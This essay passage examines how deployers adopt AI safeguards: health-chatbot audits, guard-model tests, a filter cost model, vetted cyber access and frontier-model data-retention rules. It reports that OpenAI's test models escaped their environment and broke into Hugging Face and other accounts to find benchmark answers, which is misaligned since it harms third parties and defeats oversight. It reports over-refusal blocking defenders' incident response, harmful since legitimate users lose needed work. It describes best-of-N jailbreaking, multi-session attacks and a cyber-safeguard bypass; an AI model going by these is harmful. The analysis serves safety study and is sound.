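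The audit of medical GPTs by Ogundoyin and colleagues is more recent and larger. From the 6,233 they found, they chose 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle and 250 from the bottom. They gave each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored the risk that the GPT broke OpenAI's policies. Of the 1,500, 49.8% scored above the researchers' threshold. Human reviewers agreed with Gemini's scores about nine times out of ten.

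The rate was highest among the most used GPTs (54.3%) and lowest in the bottom group (33.6%). Since two thirds of the sample came from the top group, the rate across all medical GPTs is probably somewhat lower than 49.8%. But the top group matters more for coverage because people use those chatbots most. The main weakness of this result is that the score rests on how a creator advertised the GPT. A chatbot named "Instant Diagnosis AI" may look like a violation even if it sends every patient to a doctor, and one with a modest description may look compliant even if it recommends drug doses.

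A second test in the same study comes closer to the standard set out above, because it covers a named requirement that anyone can check by opening a link. OpenAI requires custom GPTs that exchange data with outside services to link to a privacy policy. Of 170 medical GPTs with such connections, only 73 (43%) had a policy that the researchers could open. The researchers found no outside web domain for 62 of the others. Excluding those 62 raises the share to 68% (73 of 108). Most of the remaining 35 had broken links, discontinued services or a link to a company's home page.

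*Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found a better result for GPTs in general, with accessible privacy policies for 92 of 109 outside domains, or 84%. It also reports that OpenAI does not review what the policies contain. The lack of review seems to matter, because when Ogundoyin and colleagues scored 38 policies, nearly 70% fell below their threshold for adequate disclosure. Deployers therefore supplied the link OpenAI asked for fairly often, but much less often linked to an adequate policy. These rates can't be generalized to filters or human review, which cost more than a disclosure and are harder for outsiders to check.

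*On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found a similar problem among popular health chatbots on Google Play. Some did not comply with the store's policies, and some had security flaws that an attacker could exploit.

### What a deployer gets by adding nothing

Adoption would matter less if a model accessed through an API were as well protected as the developer's own chatbot. The 2026 voting test didn't settle this, because it covered only elections. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) submitted sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through their websites and APIs, and found that moderation was consistently stricter on the websites. A company that builds on the API without adding safeguards therefore gives its users less filtering than the developer gives its own. Some users may prefer that, since stricter moderation can block legitimate questions.

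The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research centre, made a similar comparison for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and tested Meta AI only as a finished product. Of its 420 attacks, each a multi-turn conversation meant to draw out harmful content, 145 (35%) fully succeeded. This figure combines systems that nearly always refused with much weaker ones, so it doesn't show how often a typical deployer's product fails.

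A deployer can sometimes gain a lot from a safeguard that takes little effort to add. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University, simulated 32,555 conversations between chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. The conversations used 18 chatbot APIs and covered mental health, health advice, identity and relationships. The study ran the chatbots with and without system instructions written with teenagers in mind, and scored the answers on 22 safety criteria. The failure rate was 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them.

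The missing adoption rate matters because the overall failure rate depends on it. If a share *a* of such conversations took place in products with the instructions, the average failure rate would be 43.3 − 18.4*a* percent. With half of the conversations covered, it would be 34.1%, and with all of them covered, the chatbots would still fail on about a quarter of the criteria. The calculation assumes that real teenagers and products resemble the simulation, which may not be true. The study provides an estimate of how much the instructions reduce failures, but the value of *a* is unknown.

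### The same model on different hosts

Hosts could be easier to survey than shops, because there are fewer of them and they advertise the models they offer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that host open-weight models, using data from the last quarter of 2025. The team works at QingCheng.AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that hosts differ because it is also behind AI Ping, a service that routes requests between them.

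Li and colleagues found 29 hosts, 23 of which offered the same version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. The hosts differed in speed, in how much text they accepted at once and in how they reported errors. The researchers also list "safety wrappers" among the things that can vary, but their research questions concern price, speed, capacity, compatibility and errors. A business that used such a comparison to switch to a faster host could lose a safety filter without knowing it.

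A host can get a setting wrong by accident. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described how OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored differently on the same test depending on who hosted it. Microsoft traced its low score to outdated software that ignored the customer's choice of how long the model should reason, and fixed it. This fault affected accuracy, and people noticed it because someone had published a comparison of scores. A faulty safety filter might go unnoticed for longer, because there is no similar public comparison of hosts' filters.

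### What developers have changed since 2024

Developers' requirements are easier to study because they are public. In February 2024, *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, by the US think tank Center for American Progress, criticised developers for requiring almost nothing of companies that used their APIs while applying modest safeguards to their own chatbots. Six months later, the think tank rechecked the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) reports that none of the six had made the changes the think tank recommended.

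The follow-up prioritized four of the recommendations. Users should be able to report problems to the developer as well as the deployer. Safety tools such as filters should be on by default, and developers should require them. Developers should publish comparable reports on violations and enforcement. They should also write clear instructions to help deployers comply. All six companies already offered safety tools, at least three of them for free, but only Microsoft reviewed a customer's reasons before allowing weaker filtering or monitoring.

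These reviews are no longer current, and they covered what developers required, not how many deployers used the tools. A deployer may run an optional filter or ignore one that its contract requires.

Developers have made the most progress on instructions, such as OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard. They have also made some progress on tools and requirements, including OpenAI's own risk checks and the human oversight clause in Amazon's Ergo licence. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) introduced a way for a company to impose the same filters on every AWS account it owns. Previously, administrators had to set up filters in each account separately and could leave a department without any if they forgot it.

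The central recommendation, that filters be on by default for every deployer, is still only partly in place. OpenAI's free filter and AWS's new control are both optional. AWS advertises that its guardrails block up to 88% of harmful content, but that figure applies only when a customer has turned the filter on. If half of harmful requests went through accounts with the filter on, it would block at most 44% of all harmful requests.

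User reporting has advanced less. OpenAI's reporting form for gpt-oss is little help to customers who don't know which model a shop uses. Enforcement reports would only partly show how many deployers adopt recommended safeguards, because a count of suspended accounts leaves out deployers that neglected a safeguard and weren't caught.

### Large firms, start-ups and individuals

Some large regulated firms adopt safeguards, but there is no figure for how many do. In the study by Gao and colleagues, one interviewee who built products for banks masked customers' personal details before the model received them. Another had to document choices about models and risks for the company's audit, and a third dropped ideas when the legal or compliance team objected. All three worked at large organisations. Such firms employ people to make these checks, and the new AWS control suits them well, but it would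 be a guess to say that most of them filter requests to their AI models.

A survey of businesses could narrow this down if researchers asked about a particular safeguard and inspected some of the products. Without inspection, it would have the same weakness as the Prolific survey. If the sponsor sold guardrails, readers would have more reason to doubt the results, because a low adoption figure would help the sponsor's sales.

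The evidence on start-ups is weaker. Five of the 16 interviewees worked at small organisations, and the study does not break down its results by size. It contrasts what it calls a large company, where staff must encrypt data before transferring it, with a small team that only agreed not to take devices with sensitive data out of the office. However, its list of participants describes both organisations as small. The interviewee who used Llama Guard worked at a medium-sized company, so smaller companies do not necessarily go without external safeguards.

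Individuals are the best studied group because of the GPT Store. About 54% of the medical GPTs came from creators who had published only one, and one creator had published 690. But these creators have few safeguards to adopt. They can write careful instructions, yet they can't put a guard model between the user and ChatGPT, so their record is a poor guide to individual programmers who use the API and could add one. People who run downloaded models at home don't appear in any store, and internet scans find only those whose servers are open to outsiders.

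The most valuable missing figures are the share of API customers that filter requests, the share of cloud traffic that passes through a configured filter, and the share of hosts that run a filter. The number of customers that have switched off a default filter is also not public. Microsoft probably had at least some of that data in 2024, because customers had to apply for weaker filtering or monitoring and state their size, industry and reasons.

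## Why do deployers leave safeguards out?

A company can approve of a safeguard and still leave it out, because the company pays for it while other people get most of the benefit. From the shop's own point of view, a safeguard is worth adding if

*s* × *p* × *H* > *c* + *w*

On the left, *H* is the expected monthly harm without the safeguard, *p* is the share of that harm the safeguard prevents, and *s* is the share of the harm that falls on the shop. On the right, *c* is the safeguard's running cost and *w* is the value of the legitimate requests it wrongly blocks.

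### An invented example

Suppose fraudsters use the shop's assistant to write phishing emails. The expected harm in this fictional example is $40,000 a month, mostly to people who have never bought anything from the shop. A filter would prevent 90% of that harm, or $36,000 a month. It would cost $2,000 a month to run and block legitimate business worth $2,500, for a total cost of $4,500. Society as a whole would be better off with the filter, but the shop bears only 10% of the harm, through complaints and lost trade. The filter would therefore save the shop only $3,600 a month, so the shop leaves it out because it is $900 a month better off without it.

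The break-even share is 12.5% (4,500 ÷ 36,000). If the shop bore more of the harm than that, it would add the filter without anyone telling it to. Other changes can also tip the decision:

| Change to the example | Shop's monthly gain | Shop's monthly cost | Does it add the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,600 | $4,500 | No |
| Liability or bad publicity raises the shop's share of the harm to 15% | $5,400 | $4,500 | Yes |
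| Going without the filter adds a 5% monthly risk of losing model access worth $20,000 | $4,600 | $4,500 | Yes, barely |
| The filter costs $1,000 to run | $3,600 | $3,500 | Yes, barely |
| The host runs the filter for free | $3,600 | $2,500 | Yes |
| The model would have refused half of what the filter blocks | $1,800 | $4,500 | No |

The last row is awkward for developers because the better a model's built-in safeguards are, the less an external one adds. In this case, the break-even share doubles to 25%. In the free-filter row, *c* is still above zero because a guard model that is free to download still needs a computer to run on.

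The shop also has to guess most of these numbers. A shop that has never caught a fraudster may assume *H* is close to zero, and it is unlikely to learn otherwise if it keeps no logs.

Developers face the same kind of choice. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how a company decides whether to release an open-weight model, and gives a private developer's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm that it bears itself. A social planner would count all of the harm. This gap exists even when no one is careless or malicious, so better instructions alone may not close it.

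### Delay, running costs and staff

A live filter makes every customer wait. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow, for cases where the quality of the labels matters more than speed. In its own products, OpenAI sometimes runs the slow check in the background and can still step in. The shop could do something similar with refunds, because it can hold a payment for a minute while the guard model finishes. A background check would not work for a phishing email, because the fraudster can copy the text as soon as it appears on the screen.

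A small classifier trained for one purpose is faster, but someone first has to collect and label the examples, and many deployers have nobody to do that. The builders studied by Gao and colleagues also struggled with poor documentation and gaps in their own knowledge. Small companies tend to have fewer resources for safety work. In a company with two programmers, staff time may be a bigger burden than the hosting bill, because one of them has to write the policy, check what the filter blocks and respond to the customers it turned away.

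### Harmless requests that look harmful

How many customers would it turn away? Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested two guard models that anyone can download, WildGuard and Llama Guard, on 100 requests of each of three kinds. The blocking rates below for harmless requests follow from the differences that the paper reports:

| Requests (100 of each) | WildGuard blocked | Llama Guard blocked |
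|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded harmful requests | 100 | 81 |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 13 | 1 |
| Harmless requests chosen because they are hard to tell from harmful ones | 78 | 10 |

Even a deployer that installs a filter has a reason to pick a weaker one than the public would want. WildGuard caught everything, but it blocked more ordinary messages than most shops would accept. If these rates held for the shop in the example, WildGuard would prevent $7,600 more harm each month than Llama Guard, and the shop would save $760 of that. It would also block 12 more of every 100 ordinary messages. The shop would choose Llama Guard if each extra percentage point of blocked messages cost it more than about $63 a month. Counting everyone's losses, Llama Guard is the better choice only if each point costs the shop more than about $633 a month.

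Real messages from a shop's customers would probably cause fewer false alarms than these test requests, since few questions about a late parcel look dangerous. But a security analyst who asks what a piece of malicious code does, or a toxicologist who asks about a lethal dose, sends the sort of request that WildGuard blocked 78 times out of 100.

### Does an added filter do anything?

A deployer might also suspect that the model would have refused the bad requests anyway. Zhang and colleagues found a simple way to check this. When a guard model blocks a request, the software returns a fixed refusal without passing the request to the main model, so anyone who runs the system can count the guard model's blocks and the main model's own refusals separately. Published tests usually report only the total of the two.

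The researchers did this for WildGuard with two open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests at a time. The guard model's share of the refusals varied enormously with how much of the request it could read:

- When it received none of the harmful content, it accounted for 0% of the refusals.
- When it read what a guard model in a real product would receive, it accounted for 41–45%. It blocked 28 to 30 requests, and the main model refused another 34 to 44.
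- When the testers gave it information that no guard model in real use would have, it accounted for 99%.

A deployer can't use the total number of refusals to tell these situations apart. In another comparison on a single model, one system refused 100 of 100 requests and another refused 91. The guard model was responsible for 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second. A company that had bought the second guard model would have been paying for nothing, at least on those requests, even though its reports would have shown a high refusal rate.

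The 99% figure should also make buyers wary of published results. Zhang and colleagues examined the test software released by several earlier projects and found that it could not separate the information a real filter would have from what only the testers knew. When they rescored one defence using only the information a real filter would have, its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 and was no longer statistically significant.

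Filters can still prevent harm. The study measures which component produced the refusals, not how much harm the filter prevented. A guard model that accounts for 45% of refusals may be blocking requests that the main model would have refused anyway, in which case removing it would change little, or it may be blocking ones that the main model would have answered. A deployer has to compare the system with and without the guard model to find out. One model complied with 60% of a set of harmful requests. Adding a guard model that could read the relevant content cut that to 2%, while two guard models that couldn't read it left the figure at 59% and 61%. On a model that already refused nearly all such requests, even a perfect filter could prevent little additional harm.

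The doubt is therefore reasonable, but a deployer can easily resolve it for its own product by recording the source of each refusal in its logs and switching the filter off for a batch of test requests.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face was under attack and found that a safeguard hindered urgent, legitimate work. The attack began on July 9 and ended on July 13, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). An autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's internal systems and obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

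Hugging Face detected the intrusion from the pattern of its security alerts, which its monitoring system sorts with a language model. The team then wanted AI agents to reconstruct what the attacking agent had done and list the credentials at risk, because the record contained more than 17,000 events, many of them failed attempts or decoys.

The team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models through their APIs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this required submitting large amounts of the attacker's real commands and code, and that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. The disclosure did not name the models. Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Forlini reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of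 that work."

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis would usually take days, but they finished it in hours. Running the model internally also kept stolen credentials and details of the attack from going to an outside provider. Hugging Face advised other defenders to test a capable self-hosted model before they need one. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

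At that point Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability on a benchmark, and the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do. It later found that they had also got into four accounts on other online services during the incident.

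OpenAI's decision fits the shop's comparison fairly well. The filters would have spoiled OpenAI's measurement, while much of the harm from leaving them out fell on Hugging Face and on strangers. In its later technical report, OpenAI states that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, an external safeguard would have made a difference here, though detecting the attack might not have stopped it in time.

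### The defenders' complaint

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a stronger conclusion than the company's disclosure did. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), he argues that it is dangerous to depend on commercial models during an attack, because they may refuse to examine malicious code or may flag the defender's account. He adds that attackers respect no such limits, and that open models let defenders work without asking for permission. Delangue has an interest in this argument because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the episode does support his claim about refusals.

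Bianco (2026), who works at Cisco's security research arm, Talos, makes the same case about corporate security teams in *The safety penalty*. When a model refuses a request, an analyst has to do the work by hand during an incident in which every hour matters. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business, but most companies could not. Bianco advises companies to track how often their models refuse legitimate requests and to have a fallback ready.

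This complaint is serious because the fault is hard to fix by improving the filter. A responder and an attacker may submit the same code and ask the same question about it, so a filter that sees only the text can't reliably tell them apart, however well it is trained. In the comparison, *w* was modest for the shop but very large for Hugging Face, because the blocked requests were most of the job.

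Developers also have reasons to be strict, because they can lose a whole product if a filter is too weak, while their customers bear most of the burden if it is too strict. In June 2026, as Forlini notes, the US government used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that someone had got around the cyber safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its own safeguards.

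Customers can leave if a model refuses too often. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote after the incident that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle only makes the US less competitive. Bianco thinks commercial models used to be enough better that customers had reason to tolerate their refusals, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap. Neither gives figures on how many customers have switched because of refusals, but the incentive to avoid them is clear, and it affects deployers too. If the shop's assistant often turns away genuine customers and a rival's doesn't, the shop may lose those customers for good, which makes *w* larger than the value of the blocked orders.

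The claim that safeguards slow only the defenders is weaker. In Commey's model, restricting access gives skilled attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey warns that even then restriction may be the better policy, because it can still stop casual attackers who would not look for a substitute. Hugging Face's case doesn't show that attackers find substitutes faster. The defender found one during the incident, and the attacker turned out to be a developer's own models, running without their usual filters. But Bianco reports that state-backed hackers moved to models they could run themselves after losing access to commercial ones, so the worry has some basis outside this incident.

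### Can vetted access solve the problem?

If the text of a request isn't enough to tell defenders from attackers, knowing the requester's identity might help. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer weaker filtering to security workers whose identity they have checked, and did so before the July attack.

OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports that by May, approved defenders met fewer refusals when they analysed malware, took apart compiled software or checked whether a fix worked. The filters still blocked activities such as stealing credentials or breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme only after the incident.

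Anthropic also had an equivalent in July, which its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes as a free programme for Opus and Sonnet at that time. Approval might therefore have helped Hugging Face with Opus but not with Fable. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention an application to either company.

Anthropic has since expanded the programme. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the programme has three tiers, and the lowest, Defense Access, explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. Both individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days, down from seven business days in October.

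This would serve a company that prepares in advance, and it answers a good part of the complaint. It keeps the strict filter for strangers while letting a hospital's security team examine the malware on its own machines. Several problems remain, however:

- Applying during an attack may be too late. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four days, so a company that applied on the first day would have spent half of it waiting, even if Anthropic met its present target.
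- Approval doesn't remove every refusal. Anthropic warns approved users that the models may still refuse some permitted work and that the filters may still block it.
- Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data. That is an obstacle for companies that rely on zero data retention, and it removes the privacy benefit that Hugging Face got from running GLM-5.2 itself.
- A security firm needs separate approval to use this access for clients, with a target of about a week. Many small companies have no security team and would call in such a firm.
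- The release channel matters again. On Amazon Bedrock, the programme is open only to a limited group of customers, because Bedrock did not support human review of safety flags when Anthropic explained the restriction in October.

SANS, a security training organisation, objected: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This seems right for emergencies. A sensible security team would get vetted access for its daily work and keep a tested open-weight model in case that access fails. The open-weight model would run without any of the developer's external safeguards. This is probably harmless for most security teams, but the developer can no longer see what they do with the model.

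None of this helps the shop with its false alarms. Checking the identity of a few thousand security professionals is feasible, but no shop will do the same for every customer who wants to return a pair of shoes. Ordinary products need a more accurate filter or one that passes doubtful cases to a person.

### Why do some deployers add safeguards anyway?

The shop in the example was only $900 a month short of adding its filter, so a fairly small push can matter.

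Defaults are probably the easiest way to get deployers to use safeguards. On most business accounts in Anthropic's programme, users keep the stricter filter after approval unless an administrator assigns the weaker one to their role or workspace. Anthropic recommends not assigning it to staff who do no security-related work. Commey's model also gives some value to defaults that users can remove, on the assumption that they can deter casual misuse even though a skilled attacker will remove them.

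Developers can also encourage deployers to adopt safeguards by making them a condition of access to models they want. Since June 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual defenders who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security with a phishing-resistant login. Organisations can instead declare that their own login system meets the standard, though a declaration is weaker evidence than an inspection. Anthropic already requires customers in its lowest tier to replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, it will stop accepting these keys from them and require phishing-resistant logins. These measures make it harder for an attacker to use a trusted customer's account. A company that would not otherwise adopt them may do so to get the better model.

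Rules and auditors also affect whether deployers adopt safeguards, at least in the large organisations that Gao and colleagues interviewed. Their study suggests that smaller companies and open-source projects may escape this enforcement.

Finally, companies add safeguards after something has gone wrong in public. Hugging Face responded to the intrusion by adding guardrails to its computer clusters and improving its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes, even on weekends. Security researchers and executives pressed OpenAI to explain what had happened. The company imposed strict controls on its research infrastructure, accepting that they would slow its research while it repaired the flaws.

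## What happens when a developer makes a safeguard compulsory?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the condition that every request and answer be stored for 30 days. The same condition applied to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which is open only to approved partners. The rule overrode the zero data retention contracts that some businesses already had. The market research firm Forrester's analysis, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, warned that a company using either model gave up its zero retention agreement for that traffic and could not opt out.

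The shop in the earlier examples could weigh the cost of a filter against its benefit and decide not to use one. Anthropic's customers had to accept storage if they wanted to use Fable 5, and some refused the model instead. Within three months Anthropic had announced a different arrangement.

### The 30-day rule

The rule applies to Covered Models, whose capabilities Anthropic considers enough of an advance to increase the risk from misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six by November 9, three versions each of Fable and Mythos. Older and cheaper models kept their existing settings.

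A company with zero data retention had to turn on storage itself. It chose a workspace (a separate area of its account) and had to accept extra contract terms from Anthropic before storage began. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's other workspaces kept zero data retention. On Microsoft's platform, the company needed a separate subscription. A bank could therefore refuse with little disruption, by barring its staff from Fable 5 and using older Claude models as before.

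Anthropic also limited who could read the records. The original version of its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to open a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers did this work, using tools that prevented copying and a log they could not alter. Anthropic automatically deleted the records after 30 days unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them.

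### What stored text adds

Under zero data retention, filters still examined each request as it arrived. Anthropic discarded the text but kept the filters' results, so the case for the new rule depends on what the text reveals beyond those results.

One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. After 400 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't distinguish the 400th attempt from the first. But Anthropic would not necessarily need the text of the requests to notice this attack. If the filter flagged most of the failures, its saved results would include hundreds of flags from one account, enough to stand out.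 So best-of-N jailbreaking is a weaker argument for storing text than it first appears.

Attacks made of harmless-looking requests are a better argument. Someone might ask in one session what software a hospital's booking site runs, in another for a program that tries a list of passwords, and in a third for a way to compress a large folder and send it elsewhere. An IT worker could have an innocent reason for each request, and a filter that reads them separately may flag none, though together they look like preparation for data theft. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a real operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

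Stolen credentials cause a similar difficulty. A company's software identifies itself to the model with a secret key, and a thief who copies the key can send requests that appear to come from a paying customer in good standing. Billing data might reveal a sudden jump in volume, but not a thief who stays within the company's usual volume and asks for different things. To notice that an insurer's account has started probing other companies' networks, a person or an automated system has to compare today's requests with last week's. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that such thefts had already happened to its business customers.

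All this supports storing text for some time, but not specifically for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for that exact number. A patient attacker could spread the work over two months, though that would at least slow the attack.

### Who refused, and what it cost Anthropic

Microsoft was the best-known objector. The day after the release, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the storage rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explained the worry that a rival could see Microsoft's customer data or business plans if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation. Microsoft has nonetheless offered Fable 5 to customers in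 its own Copilot product, as an optional preview that a customer's administrator must enable, with a warning that the model's provider controls the stored data.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark for AI reasoning, had a different reason for declining to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Storage would have exposed its private test questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic lost an independent score but hardly any revenue.

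Individuals complained too. On the forum Hacker News, lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* drew 18 comments in a day. One commenter noted that 30 days was a minimum, and that a coding agent would send Anthropic practically the whole codebase it worked on. Both points are reasonable, but the commenters may not be customers, so their complaints are weak evidence about lost sales.

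Evidence of lost business is limited. The DeepLearning.AI article says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but gives no number. Anthropic conceded that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model with data storage. They would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts to add Anthropic to the companies that hold their data. Stored text also carries a legal risk because a court can demand it. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never held their data.

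In an August risk report quoted in the DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the rule, and that it might lose business unless its competitors imposed a similar one. No public figure shows how much business it lost.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced the compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The records still exist, but the customer can hold them. For a bank that uses every option, the procedure runs as follows:

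1. The bank applies, and Anthropic decides whether it is eligible. The application form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, warns that applying does not guarantee access.
2. The bank sets up storage in its own cloud account. Its requests and the model's answers go there, and it must keep them for 30 days. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partner keeps a separate copy.
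3. The bank encrypts the records with its own keys, decides which employees may open them and logs every access.
4. Automated systems read a rolling window of the bank's traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen keys. Anthropic runs this detection on the channels it operates. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs it, and the data stays within that company's environment.
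5. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no requests or answers. The bank's security team can fetch it from the bank's storage or through an API, and feed it into the software that handles its other alerts.
6. The bank's own employees look up the underlying records and decide what to do. Anthropic's employees don't review them.

Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the bank pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company can choose only the ones it needs.

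Anthropic's software can still read the text when the customer holds the keys because, as the DeepLearning.AI article points out, a program has to decrypt the records to search them, wherever they are. Anthropic promises only that no person at Anthropic or the cloud company can read them, not that no outside system can. The arrangement also does not restore the zero data retention that customers had before June, since a mandatory copy still exists even if the customer holds it. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) made this distinction while the plan was still a rumour.

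The bank's customers might reasonably ask whether anyone could demand the copy in a lawsuit against Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which was planning something similar, had answered that question when the DeepLearning.AI article appeared.

### The exemption, and what changed in November

The system was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was. By November, the terms limited this exemption to a customer's own internal applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude. Anthropic could withdraw the exemption, for instance after misuse. Anthropic's live filters and Usage Policy still applied.

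This exemption is hard to reconcile with the original argument. If Anthropic can't detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored text, then it served some of its largest customers for nearly twelve weeks without being able to detect such misuse. Anthropic may have judged that a well-known bank using the model internally poses a much smaller risk than an unknown buyer, which seems plausible. But a thief who stole that bank's key would also have been harder to detect.

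The first customers began receiving Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Monday, November 23, according to Europa Press's *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) described the release as a public beta. Pogorelec reports that it worked on Anthropic's platform, both AWS versions of Claude and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come.

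By default, a company that does nothing, or that Anthropic finds ineligible, must still accept 30 days of data storage by Anthropic or its cloud partner to use Fable 5. Two weeks before the September announcement, Anthropic had also extended the rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstated the change. "Softens" is more accurate, as used in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

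### OpenAI's version

OpenAI faced the same technical problem but kept zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which also searches for patterns across related requests. Early customers were testing it, and OpenAI planned to begin the wider rollout in September.

The customer can keep the text on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The main difference from Anthropic's system is what happens after an alert. OpenAI's staff use the type and severity of the activity to decide whether to take action against the customer, but they don't get the text. The customer receives the full alert, investigates with its own records and can share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

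| | Anthropic's 30-day rule (still the default) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic, or with AWS or Google on services they run | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys | Provider; eligible customers can use their own | Customer | Customer |
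| Who runs detection | Anthropic or the cloud company | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| Who reviews the text | Approved staff at Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |

The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review under every arrangement because US law requires it to report such material.

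Anthropic's announcement mentions no equivalent of OpenAI's category and severity signal. If Anthropic receives nothing, it can't tell from these alerts that a customer has a serious problem, while OpenAI would at least know that something of a certain type had happened. OpenAI therefore depends somewhat less on the deployer. But a category and a severity score give OpenAI little information, and it could suspend a legitimate security company because the company's work resembles an attack.

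OpenAI's preview does not seem to have prompted Anthropic's plan, although news of the plan came out a day later and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies' positions as direct opposites. Help Net Security reports that members of a group representing the largest US banks had spent months on the design, so the work must have begun before the preview. The preview may still have influenced the timing, or the decision to exempt customers in the meantime.

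### Checks on who is asking

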